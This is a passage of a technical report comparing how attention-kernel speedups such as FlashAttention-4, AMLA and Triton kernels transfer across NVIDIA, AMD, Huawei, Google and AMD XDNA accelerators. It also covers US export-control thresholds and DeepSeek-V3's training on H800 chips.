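For x = −1.5, n is −2 and f is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.41409, and dividing by 4 gives 0.35352, which is about 0.01% below the exact value of 0.35355. The kernel then rounds the result to a 16-bit number, which can change it by up to 0.4%, so the approximation hardly matters. Engineers can adjust what fraction of the exponentials the software computes.

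The second change is conditional rescaling. Earlier versions rescale the partial output every time a row's maximum rises. FlashAttention-4 keeps the old maximum unless the new one exceeds it by more than a set threshold.

In the earlier four-score example of the running maximum, the first block had a maximum of 0.693, a sum of 1.5 and a weighted total of 25. The second block had a maximum of 1.386. If the kernel keeps 0.693 for both, the second block's exponentials are 2 and 0.5, its sum is 2.5 and its weighted total is 80. The output is (25 + 80) / (1.5 + 2.5) = 26.25, as before. Skipping the correction doesn't change the result, because the same factor multiplies the total and the sum. The threshold only has to stop the exponentials from growing too large. Stashuk and colleagues take the idea further by subtracting a fixed number, which their causal forward kernel sets from the first block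 of visible keys. The kernel recomputes any block that fails a numerical check.

In the backward pass, traffic to and from on-chip memory is the main limit. The B200 adds 256 KB of tensor memory to each processor, next to the matrix units, and FlashAttention-4 stores intermediate results there. It also uses a mode in which two processors work on one large matrix product. Each processor loads half of one input matrix, which roughly halves the traffic for that input. The pairing also halves the number of times processors add their contributions to the shared gradient for Q in HBM.

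These additions can happen in a different order each time, so two identical training runs may give slightly different results. Fixing the order makes a run reproducible but slows the backward pass to about 85–90% of its normal speed. Researchers should therefore state which mode they used when they publish a speed.

On the B200, FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,605 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 71% utilisation. In the forward pass, it was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library. The developers helped NVIDIA add their techniques to cuDNN, starting with versions 9.13 and 9.14, and they report that cuDNN has performed similarly to FlashAttention-4 since version 9.19. The speedup over cuDNN fell to about 1x on the same chip without any change to FlashAttention-4, so a figure for this speedup needs to specify the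 cuDNN version as well as the chip.

### B200 and B300

Software exponentials help on the B200 because its exponential unit is slow, which is less of a problem on the B300. Velikonivtsev and colleagues tested this with a kernel that uses only 8-bit numbers in its matrix products. On the B300, the kernel ran 17–33% faster with software exponentials turned off, so the technique's time-based gain, which is above 1 on the B200, was 0.75 to 0.85.

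Their complete 8-bit training kernel transferred much better. They compared it with the fastest available baseline on nine sets of texts, using both chips.

| Texts (tokens) | Gain on B200 | Gain on B300 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4,096 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| 16 × 4,096 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 64 × 1,024 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| One of 8,192 and 32 of 256 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
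| One of 8,192 and 224 of 256 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Mixed lengths, 16,000 in total | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| The same, with heads sharing keys and values | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Mixed lengths, 64,000 in total | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.97 |

The transfer ratios range from 0.96 to 1.04, so the B200 result was a good estimate for the B300. But Velikonivtsev and colleagues had adjusted the kernel for each chip, including the fraction of exponentials computed in software. The test therefore shows how well the gain transfers after retuning, and an unmodified kernel might do worse. The baselines also ran faster on the B300, where FlashAttention-4 took 92–95% of its B200 time.

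### Data-centre and consumer Blackwell

NVIDIA also uses the Blackwell name for consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 5090. Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) explain in *MpFA* that these cards have Blackwell matrix units and low-precision number formats but lack the data-centre chips' tensor memory and matrix instructions. A kernel written for an RTX 5090 therefore can't make full use of a data-centre chip.

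SageAttention3, an existing kernel for the RTX 5090, uses 4-bit numbers in both of attention's matrix products. Deng and colleagues built their own kernel with the same precision for a data-centre Blackwell chip, along with two alternatives. They compared the kernels' forward passes with that of 16-bit FlashAttention-4 on a text of about 64,000 tokens.

| Precision of scores / weighted sum | Gain expected from matrix speed | Measured gain |
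|---|---|---|
| 4-bit / 16-bit | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 4-bit / 8-bit | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| 4-bit / 4-bit | 4.00 | 0.87 |

The 4-bit version had the fastest matrix arithmetic but was slower than the 16-bit kernel. Softmax leaves its weights in tensor memory, where an 8-bit matrix product can read them directly. A 4-bit product reads them from on-chip memory, so the kernel must first move them there. The kernel must also calculate a scale for every 16 weights, which adds work for the softmax threads when they are already the bottleneck.

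Softmax limited even the best version. Its matrix products took 384 cycles per block instead of 1,024, or 63% less, but the total fell only 28%, from 1,707 to 1,235 cycles, because softmax and data movement took about as long as before.

These results conflict with Hu's gain of up to 2.13 from a 4-bit forward kernel on another data-centre Blackwell product. The two tests differ in several ways, and Hu's kernel avoids calculating exact exponentials, which affects its accuracy. Velikonivtsev and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between that kernel's output and an exact reference, compared with more than 0.998 for 8-bit kernels. A faster chip-specific kernel may therefore be less accurate.

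### Tuning many kernels automatically

Rewriting a kernel for each chip takes skilled engineers a long time, so some researchers are trying to automate it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster GPU code. On the A100, its versions of 250 kernels from the KernelBench test set were on average 3.12 times as fast as the default versions. The median speedup was 1.42 times and the maximum was 120 times.

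The average depends heavily on a few extreme results. Without the one kernel that ran 120 times as fast, it would fall from 3.12 to 2.65. Such a large speedup probably comes more from a very inefficient baseline or a test error than from good use of the A100, so it is the first result to check.

The median of 1.42 is a better starting point than the average for estimating results on another chip. It is still specific to the A100, because the system searched for code that ran fast on that chip. A useful transfer test would run the old and new versions of each kernel on the second chip and calculate a separate transfer ratio for each of the 250 kernels. Comparing only the two averages could hide many kernels that became slower.

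Using the system again on the second chip would test something different, namely whether the tuning method transfers even if the tuned code doesn't.

### The method transfers, but the tuned kernel doesn't

Every version of FlashAttention since 2022 has processed attention in blocks and kept the scores out of HBM. This technique has worked on every NVIDIA chip discussed here, and its gain over standard attention was similar on the A100 and H100. The code that implements it is much less portable. FlashAttention-3 depends on matrix instructions that the A100 lacks, and FlashAttention-4's backward pass depends on Blackwell's tensor memory.

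The best published 16-bit forward speeds show how performance changed with and without a kernel rewrite. The figure for FlashAttention-2 on the H100 is calculated from its utilisation.

| Chip | Kernel | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 230 | 73% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | about 350 | 35% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3, first published version | 740 | 75% |
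| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1,605 | 71% |

Utilisation returned to between 71% and 75% after each rewrite, and speed rose by about as much as the chip's peak did, 3.2 times from the A100 to the H100 and 2.2 times from the H100 to the B200.

This creates a risk of double counting. Attention ran 3.2 times as fast with FlashAttention-3 on the H100 as with FlashAttention-2 on the A100. FlashAttention-3's gain on the H100 mostly recovered utilisation that FlashAttention-2 had lost in the move from the A100. A forecaster who multiplied the H100's 3.2-fold advantage in peak speed by FlashAttention-3's speedup of up to 2.0 times over FlashAttention-2 would expect a 6.4-fold increase.

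## Moving kernels to AMD, Huawei and Google accelerators

Engineers had to rewrite FlashAttention to keep it fast when moving from one NVIDIA chip to another, and other makers' chips differ more. Engineers can carry over three things to such a chip: the algorithm, such as processing attention in blocks with a running maximum; the source code, which they can recompile or translate; and the tuned settings, such as the block size that ran fastest on the old chip. In tests on AMD and Huawei chips, the algorithm kept most of its benefit, translated code was often slow, and reused settings performed poorly.

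### One kernel on an A100 and an AMD MI250

In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) of IBM compared all three on NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250. They focused on running language models rather than training them. Their tests use the tensor shapes of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model in which 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values.

| Attention program | Runs on | Lines of code |
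|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's plain version | Both | 29 |
| FlashAttention library | NVIDIA | 69,197 |
| AMD's version of that library | AMD | 52,489 |
| IBM's kernel in Triton | Both | 1,100 |

With 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, the plain PyTorch version was 6 to 13 times slower than the tuned library for the same chip. FlashAttention's algorithm therefore brought a large gain on both chips. If the slowdown was 6-fold on one chip and 13-fold on the other, the transfer ratio is about 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Engineers still had to change over 40% of the NVIDIA library's source code by hand to make it fast on the MI250.

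The Triton kernel is the same code on both chips, but its settings are not. An autotuner compiles the kernel with many combinations of settings, times each one and keeps the fastest. Ringlein and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of this per chip, about 80% of it spent compiling. The tuned kernel was between 0.78 and 2.3 times as fast as the best library. (The abstract says it outperforms the libraries "by up to 230%", but the body of the paper makes clear that this means 2.3 times as fast.)

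They then ran each chip's best settings on the other chip. The kernel lost at least 20% of its speed, and in the worst case, with MI250 settings on the A100, it ran at 7% of its speed with the A100's own settings. Some settings didn't run on the other chip at all. Since the algorithm and source code were identical, an engineer who forgot to retune could mistake a fourteenfold slowdown for a property of the chip.

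A simpler kernel, which normalises the numbers passing between layers, gave a similar result. NVIDIA-style code translated automatically for the MI250 was on average more than 20% slower than the tuned Triton version. The same code was usually 2–10% faster than Triton on the A100, the chip its developers had mainly written it for.

In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues (2025) later improved a Triton kernel step by step on NVIDIA's H100 and AMD's MI300. They timed Llama 3.1 8B answering one request with a 500-token prompt. On the H100, the first version ran at 19.7% of FlashAttention-3's speed and the last at 98.6–105.9%, a 5.0- to 5.4-fold speedup. On the MI300 the speedup was 5.9-fold, so the transfer ratio for all the changes together was 1.1 to 1.2.

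The individual changes transferred less evenly. The last one reduced the time spent starting kernels, which in Triton is 100 to 300 microseconds per start. Recording the kernels as a graph removes most of that time, but the recorded graph always starts as many copies of the kernel as the longest possible request would need. The final version starts a fixed number of copies, slightly below the number of processors, and gives each copy more work. This change saved about 6% of the time on the H100 for the longest outputs and about half on the MI300, a difference that an engineer could not have predicted from the chips' peak speeds and bandwidths. Starting kernels took up a larger share of the total time on the MI300.

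### Newer AMD chips

AMD's MI350X has nearly the same specifications as NVIDIA's B200. Its peak 16-bit throughput is 2,300 TFLOP/s, compared with 2,250 for the B200, and both chips have up to 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Their break-even intensities are therefore 288 and 281 FLOP per byte, and the roofline model predicts a transfer ratio of almost exactly 1.

The prediction does not account for how the processors manage their registers. On the H100, FlashAttention-3 runs 16% faster with a separate loading group, which gives most of its registers to the computing groups. AMD's hardware divides registers evenly among the groups, so a loading group keeps registers that it hardly uses. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement for matrix multiplication on the MI355X, a faster version of the MI350X. The best kernel with loading groups reached 1,278 TFLOP/s. Removing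 them allowed each block of the output to be larger and raised the speed to 1,610 TFLOP/s. Separate loading groups therefore multiplied the speed by 1.16 on the H100 and by 0.79 on the MI355X, though in different kernels.

AMD's compiler also slowed the kernels. The hardware can feed certain registers directly into a matrix instruction, but the compiler doesn't let programmers do this and adds instructions that copy the data first. Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler and assigned the registers themselves. This sped up their backward attention kernel from 855 to 1,024 TFLOP/s at 4,096 tokens, about the same as AMD's own kernel in hand-written assembly (1,018).

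*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains its recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on, on both the B200 and the MI350X. Meta's engineers wrote new kernels, chose block sizes with a formula instead of trial runs, and changed the models to use the MI350X's larger memory (288 GB, compared with the B200's 180 GB). These changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as the directly ported version. Across a set of production models, the MI350X then averaged 101% of the B200's throughput.

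The comparison is uneven because Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts for air cooling and the MI350X to 1,000 watts. A B200 at its more usual 1,000 watts would probably be faster. The models also aren't language models, so the 101% figure is weak evidence about attention.

### How Huawei's Ascend chips divide the work

Chinese developers use Huawei's Ascend accelerators partly because export controls limit their access to NVIDIA's chips. When an Ascend chip computes attention, its cube cores multiply matrices and its separate vector cores do the rest of the arithmetic, including softmax. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the following storage for each of the two dies (pieces of silicon) in an Ascend 910.

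| Storage on one die | Size |
|---|---|
| HBM | 64 GB, at 1.6 TB/s |
| L2 cache, shared by all cores | 192 MB |
| Each of 24 cube cores | 512 KB (L1) and 256 KB (L0) |
| Each of 48 vector cores | 192 KB |

On a GPU, each processor's matrix units and ordinary arithmetic units share on-chip memory, but the Ascend's matrix units, called cube cores, can pass data to its vector cores only through the L2 cache or HBM. In attention, a cube core computes a block of scores, a vector core turns them into weights, a cube core multiplies the weights by the values, and a vector core rescales the running output. FlashAttention can still keep the scores out of HBM, but they have to go through the L2 cache to a vector core, and the weights have to return the same way.

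The roofline model doesn't account for these trips. Liao and colleagues report 614 TFLOP/s as 86.8% of the peak, so the two dies together peak at about 707 TFLOP/s. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s gives a break-even intensity of 221 FLOP per byte, between the 40 GB A100's 201 and the H100 SXM's 295. For the GPT-2-sized benchmark used earlier, the model predicts a gain of 9.2 from FlashAttention, the same as for the H100, but a real kernel reaches this gain only if it hides the traffic between the cores.

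### FastAttention's two levels of blocks

*FastAttention* (Lin, Yu et al., 2024) adapted FlashAttention-2 to Huawei's Ascend 910B. The first version was a direct port with a single, small block size. Each block of keys passes from a cube core to a vector core and back, and the cores have to synchronise at every exchange. With 128 keys per block, a text of 16,384 tokens has 128 blocks, so each group of queries goes through this exchange 128 times. Small blocks also leave much of the cube core's L1 memory empty.

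The second version uses two block sizes:

1. Cube and vector cores exchange large blocks. With 512 keys per block, for example, the same text needs only 32 exchanges.
2. Within a cube core, the kernel splits each large block into small ones that fit the L1 and L0 memories.
3. At both levels, the kernel loads the next block while it processes the current one.

Lin and colleagues compared both versions with standard attention. The direct port was 2.55 to 7 times as fast, and the two-level version was 3.65 to 10.7 times as fast. If the ends of the two ranges come from the same cases, the two-level version was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. In a separate test, larger outer blocks cut the running time by 26–37% at 4,096 tokens and by 38–45% at 16,384, which is consistent with longer texts needing more exchanges.

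These gains look larger than FlashAttention's 5.7x speedup on the A100, but the baselines are different programs, and a slow baseline on newer software would inflate the Ascend figure. The whole-model result suggests that something like this happened. With a 512-token prompt, Llama 2 7B generated 57.0 tokens a second with FastAttention and 11.0 without it, a 5.2x gain. By Amdahl's law, even a 10.7x kernel speedup could produce that gain only if attention took 89% of the original running time, but attention accounts for about 2% of the model's operations at this length. Most of the gain must come from the baseline's overheads or from other differences between the two programs.

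### AMLA: rescaling by integer addition

Huawei engineers wrote AMLA, a kernel for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's variant of attention in which all the heads share one compressed store of keys and values. They designed it for decoding, when a model generates one or two tokens at a time. The running output in this variant has 128 rows (one per head) and 512 columns. At four bytes a number, it takes 256 KB, too much to keep in the vector cores' memory along with their other data.

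Ordinary FlashAttention rescales the attention output whenever a row's maximum rises. To do this on the Ascend, a vector core would have to load the old output and the new partial result, then write the sum back, which moves 768 KB for each block of 512 keys. The block's compressed keys and values take up only 576 KB, so rescaling would move more data than loading them.

Liao and colleagues avoid the trip by changing the number where it is stored. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and the exponent begins at the 24th bit from the right. Adding n to the exponent multiplies the number by 2ⁿ. If the chip treats the same 32 bits as an integer, it can do this by adding n × 2²³:

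$$F \times 2^{n} \;\leftrightarrow\; I + n \times 2^{23}$$

Here F is the floating-point number and I is the integer with the same bits. For example, 3.0 has the same bits as the integer 1,077,936,128. Subtracting 2²³ (8,388,608) leaves 1,069,547,520, which has the same bits as 1.5. The Ascend can add to a number in memory without first loading it into a core, so the vector cores no longer have to move the output.

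The trick works only for powers of 2, and the correction FlashAttention needs usually isn't a power of 2. AMLA rounds the correction to a power of 2 and multiplies the remaining factor, which lies between 0.71 and 1.41, into the softmax weights. Rounding those weights to 16 bits would add an error each time, so the kernel also adds a small compensating amount to the integer. With this compensation, AMLA's errors on random test data were almost the same as ordinary FlashAttention's.

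The other main change is that the kernel computes the scores of two blocks and the softmax of one before the main loop begins. The cube cores then always have a matrix product ready while the vector cores work on another block's softmax.

Liao and colleagues compared AMLA with a GPU that peaks at 989 TFLOP/s and has 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. These are four of the twelve cases, all with 96 requests at a time.

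| Stored tokens | New tokens per step | Ascend time (µs) | Ascend utilisation | GPU time (µs) | GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 95 | 40.9% | 85 | 32.6% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 830 | 74.5% | 766 | 57.8% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 135 | 57.3% | 115 | 48.1% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1,427 | 86.8% | 1,314 | 67.4% |

The GPU was 4% to 17% faster than the Ascend in all twelve cases, despite its lower utilisation, because its peak is 1.4 times as high.

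With one new token per step, part of the difference in utilisation comes from the chips rather than the kernels. The job does 242 FLOP per byte, above the Ascend's break-even of 221 but below the GPU's 295, so memory bandwidth limits the GPU to at most 82% utilisation. With two new tokens, the job does twice as many FLOP per byte and both chips are compute-bound. FlashMLA, DeepSeek's kernel for the H800, reaches 66.7% of that chip's stated peak, or 80% of the peak at the lower clock speed the chip sustains under load.

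None of these figures shows how much time the integer trick saves. Measuring that would require timing the same job on the Ascend with ordinary rescaling. Even a measured gain might not carry over to a GPU, where the running output can stay in registers next to the arithmetic units and does not have to be moved.

### Missing number formats

The FLOP rate for a given number format applies only if the chip has hardware for that format. Huawei's 910 generation, including the 910B and 910C, has no hardware for matrix arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). In September 2025, the company announced that its 950 series would add it.

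FlashAttention-3 was about 1.6 times as fast with FP8 as with 16-bit numbers on the H100. On an Ascend 910, a kernel would have to convert FP8 inputs to 16 bits before multiplying them. It would still read half as many bytes, but if it were compute-bound, the conversion would make it slightly slower than with 16-bit inputs, so the transfer ratio would be about 0.6 at best. The 910's matrix units accept 8-bit integers, but these round numbers differently from FP8, so a developer would have to check the model's loss again.

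A missing number format can also change the number of operations. The MI350X has no hardware for TF32, a 19-bit format that NVIDIA's matrix units accept, and Zhang and colleagues cite the overhead of emulating it as one reason matrix multiplication remains a weak point. Emulation typically splits each number into a high and a low 16-bit part and computes three products instead of one. If a new method needs TF32 for a matrix product that the old method did in 16 bits, its operation-based gain would be 1 on the B200 and about 1/3 on the MI350X. The gain would then no longer cancel out of the transfer ratio.

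### Google's TPU and chips that keep data on-chip

Google's TPUs don't run NVIDIA's CUDA code, so Google wrote attention kernels for them in Pallas, the kernel language of its JAX software. These kernels also process keys and values in blocks with a running maximum, but the best block sizes differ because a TPU has only one or two large cores, each with megabytes of on-chip memory, while a GPU has over a hundred processors with a few hundred kilobytes each. The 2 MB score matrix of one GPT-2 head could fit in a TPU core's memory, so software that merges the three steps has less need for small blocks on short texts. But most TPU generations multiply matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 units, so heads 64 wide, like GPT-2's, would leave half the grid idle and lower the utilisation of any attention kernel.

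AMD's XDNA chips, AI accelerators for laptops, keep even more of the work on-chip. They use the laptop's ordinary memory instead of HBM, and the program controls which data goes into the 64 KB beside each arithmetic unit and which into shared memories of 512 KB. *Programming AMD XDNA™ NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the attention times below for two generations of the design, in milliseconds, with 4,096 tokens and GPT-2-sized heads.

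| Where the scores go | XDNA 1 | XDNA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory | 378.0 | 112.2 |
| Shared on-chip memory | 264.6 | 34.1 |
| Memory beside the arithmetic units | 250.0 | 17.2 |

Moving the scores from shared memory to the memory beside the arithmetic units doubled the speed on XDNA 2 but raised it by only 6% on XDNA 1, a transfer ratio of 0.53. The roofline calculation used for HBM also explains this difference when applied to shared memory. With scores in shared memory, the kernel does at most 32 FLOP for each byte it moves there. XDNA 1 breaks even at 10.7 FLOP per byte, so the kernel was already compute-bound. XDNA 2 has faster arithmetic and breaks even at 33.7, so shared-memory bandwidth still limited the kernel. A kernel that no longer uses much off-chip bandwidth can therefore still gain from better data placement, but the relevant break-even is the one for the next level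 of memory on the chip.

### A single number for portability

Researchers in high-performance computing often summarise such results with a metric that John Pennycook and two colleagues at Intel proposed in 2016. It takes a program's efficiency e on each chip in a set H and forms the harmonic mean:

$$\text{portability} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{|H|}{\sum_{i \in H} 1/e_i} & \text{if the program runs on every chip} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

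Here |H| is the number of chips. The harmonic mean is appropriate because running time is proportional to 1/e. If each chip is given work that would take an hour at full efficiency, the metric is the ideal total time divided by the actual total.

Utilisation is one possible measure of efficiency. The table uses the best figures above for the A100, H100 and Ascend 910. The results are only an illustration, because the metric should be calculated from the same job on every chip and the Ascend figure comes from decoding.

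| What is moved | A100 | H100 | Ascend 910 | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention's algorithm, with a new kernel for each chip | 73% | 75% | 87% | 78% |
| FlashAttention-2's source code | 73% | 35% | Doesn't run | 0 |

The algorithm scores 3 / (1/0.73 + 1/0.75 + 1/0.87) = 3 / 3.85 = 0.78, or 78%. The source code scores 0 because it doesn't run on the Ascend, though it would score 47% over the two NVIDIA chips alone. Translating it for the Ascend might not raise the score much, because one poor result pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If the translated code reached 10% on the Ascend, it would score only 21% over all three chips, compared with an ordinary average of 39%.

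Efficiency can also mean speed relative to the best known program for the chip, as in IBM's comparison. An unchanged program's score then drops when someone writes a faster one. For the backward pass of Llama's attention on the MI355X, Hu and colleagues found that AMD's assembly library ran at 30% of the best speed and PyTorch at 24%. The library would have scored much higher before their faster kernel existed.

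### Slow chip or immature software

A new chip may run slowly because of its design or because nobody has yet optimised its kernels, and a single measurement can't distinguish between these causes. Meta's MI350X results were up to a third worse before its engineers adapted their software. Hu and colleagues note that even on NVIDIA's H100, open-source attention kernels didn't run at full speed until two years after the chip's release. A result from a chip's first year or two should therefore count as a lower limit on what the chip can do, with the roofline prediction as the upper limit.

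Wang and colleagues' tests show how a slow program can hide the gain from a good idea. Besides the versions in the table above, they ran an attention program called DATO on XDNA 1. It keeps the scores on-chip, so it should be faster than the version that sends them to off-chip memory. They measured it as slower at every text length, taking 1,220 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens compared with 378. (They write that DATO improved on that version, but their own timings contradict this.) The two better-written programs show a gain of 1.4 to 1.5 times from keeping scores on-chip, whereas DATO alone would suggest that doing so makes attention three times slower on XDNA 1.

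When software for a chip is immature, the measured gain can be too small because the new kernel is unoptimised, or too large because the baseline is, as probably happened with FastAttention's whole-model result. Comparing each program's speed with the chip's roofline limit, as well as with the other program's speed, shows which one is falling short of that limit.

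## Gains on chips subject to export controls

NVIDIA's H800 and H20 run the same kernels as its H100, so developers who move to them don't need to rewrite their kernels. The hardware differs because NVIDIA cut the specifications that US export rules measure to bring both chips below the limits. Which efficiency gains carry over depends on which specifications NVIDIA cut.

### What the US rules measure

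The main quantity is total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo and colleagues give as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

Here R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps without sparsity, in trillions per second, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so 2R is the usual TFLOP/s figure. The H20 does 148 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. With 8-bit numbers it does 296 TFLOP/s, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

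The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could avoid the TPP limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large chip.

The limits have changed several times. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of total input and output bandwidth. The A100 and H100 met both conditions. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. A 2023 revision covered those two as well, and later rules added limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though not on HBM already packaged with a processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues list these thresholds for processors as of January 2025:

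| Control category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 has a TPP of just under 2,400 and an area of about 814 mm², the same as the H100's. Its density is therefore 2.9, and it falls outside every row. Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the H20 faster memory than the H100. In April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence anyway, as did any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth.

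### Licences and deliveries in 2026

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, officials review license applications for China case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s, and so do weaker chips such as the H20. The B200, with a TPP of at least 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, still faces a presumption of denial.

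For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can be at most half of what US customers have received. An independent US laboratory must check each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sale won't delay US orders. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from other countries.

China has its own restrictions. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, Chinese officials would reportedly approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. The US government also takes 25% of the sales. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* says the United States cleared the H20 half a year before the H200 and later licensed ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the firms held back after guidance from Beijing.

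Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each firm is allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. As of late August 2026, firms could get a licence for the H200, but few of the chips were in China.

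Huawei's Ascend chips carry a different legal risk. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without its permission may violate US rules, because Huawei probably relied on US technology to design or make them.

### What each chip lost

The table compares the restricted chips with their counterparts. Link bandwidth is the total in both directions over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips.

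| Chip | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Break-even (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 153 |
| A800, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | 153 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 |
| H800 SXM | 989 | 3.35 | 400 | 295 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 | 37 |
| H200 SXM | 989 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 |

The A800 and H800 have less link bandwidth than their counterparts, the A100 and H100. The H800 also lacks most of the H100's 64-bit arithmetic throughput, which scientific simulations need but language models don't. Each chip has the same break-even intensity as its counterpart, so the roofline model predicts a transfer ratio of 1 for any kernel that runs on a single chip.

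Slower links only slightly reduce the gain for a whole training step. Suppose a step on the H100 spends 10% of its time waiting for links and 14% on attention. On the H800, the wait is 2.25 times as long, so the step takes 12.5% longer. Doubling the speed of attention would make the whole step 1.066 times as fast on the H800, compared with 1.075 times on the H100.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth, so reducing memory traffic yields a slightly smaller gain. For the GPT-2-sized benchmark used earlier, the roofline model predicts a gain from FlashAttention of 8.6 on the H200 and 9.2 on the H100. On the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, the predicted gain is only 1.5.

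### FlashMLA on the H800

DeepSeek's FlashMLA kernel, which computes multi-head latent attention during text generation, is the best test of how well attention runs on an H800. *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (Li and Liu, 2025) reports 3,000 GB/s on memory-bound jobs (90% of the H800's bandwidth) and 660 TFLOP/s on compute-bound jobs (67% of its stated peak). Neither figure suggests that the H800's slower links between chips limit the kernel.

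The type of job depends on the number of query rows, which is the number of heads on the chip times the number of new tokens per request. For each stored token, the kernel reads about 2d bytes, where d is the width of the compressed entry, and each query row does about 4d operations on it. The intensity is therefore about 2 FLOP per byte for each row, and the kernel is compute-bound when

$$\text{rows} \ge \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{P}{W}$$

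with P the arithmetic rate and W the memory bandwidth. Li and Liu use 865 TFLOP/s for P, because the H800 lowers its clock under load, and get a threshold of about 128 rows. DeepSeek keeps all 128 heads on each chip, so even one new token per request reaches it.

The April 2025 version of FlashMLA raised the speed of compute-bound jobs from 580 to 660 TFLOP/s, a factor of 1.14, but made memory-bound jobs about 2% slower. The running output takes up half of a processor's registers, so two outputs would leave no room for other data. Two groups of threads therefore can't each hold an output and take turns, as they do in FlashAttention-3. Li and Liu instead gave each group half of the output's columns. While one group computes its softmax, the other uses the matrix units, and then they exchange weights.

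An H100 has the same registers and matrix units as the restricted chip, so the gain should carry over, but there is no matching test. Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, ran an earlier version of FlashMLA on an H100 and measured 144 TFLOP/s and 1,199 GB/s. The restricted chip's 660 TFLOP/s above is 4.6 times as high, but the jobs were too different for a fair comparison of the chips. Hazy Research used 16 heads per chip and only four prompts, of 1,696 to 45,118 tokens, which are hard to divide evenly among the processors.

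### Training DeepSeek-V3 with slower links

Slower links matter more when a model is spread over many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. V3 is a mixture of experts, and each token goes to eight experts that may be in different servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would take about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek's engineers made several changes to reduce or hide it:

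- They avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix multiplication across chips and needs fast links. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, connect this choice with the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth.
- They limited each token to four servers. A token's data crosses the network once per server, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips.
- They wrote DualPipe, a training schedule that runs one batch's communication during another's computation.
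- They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors for communication.

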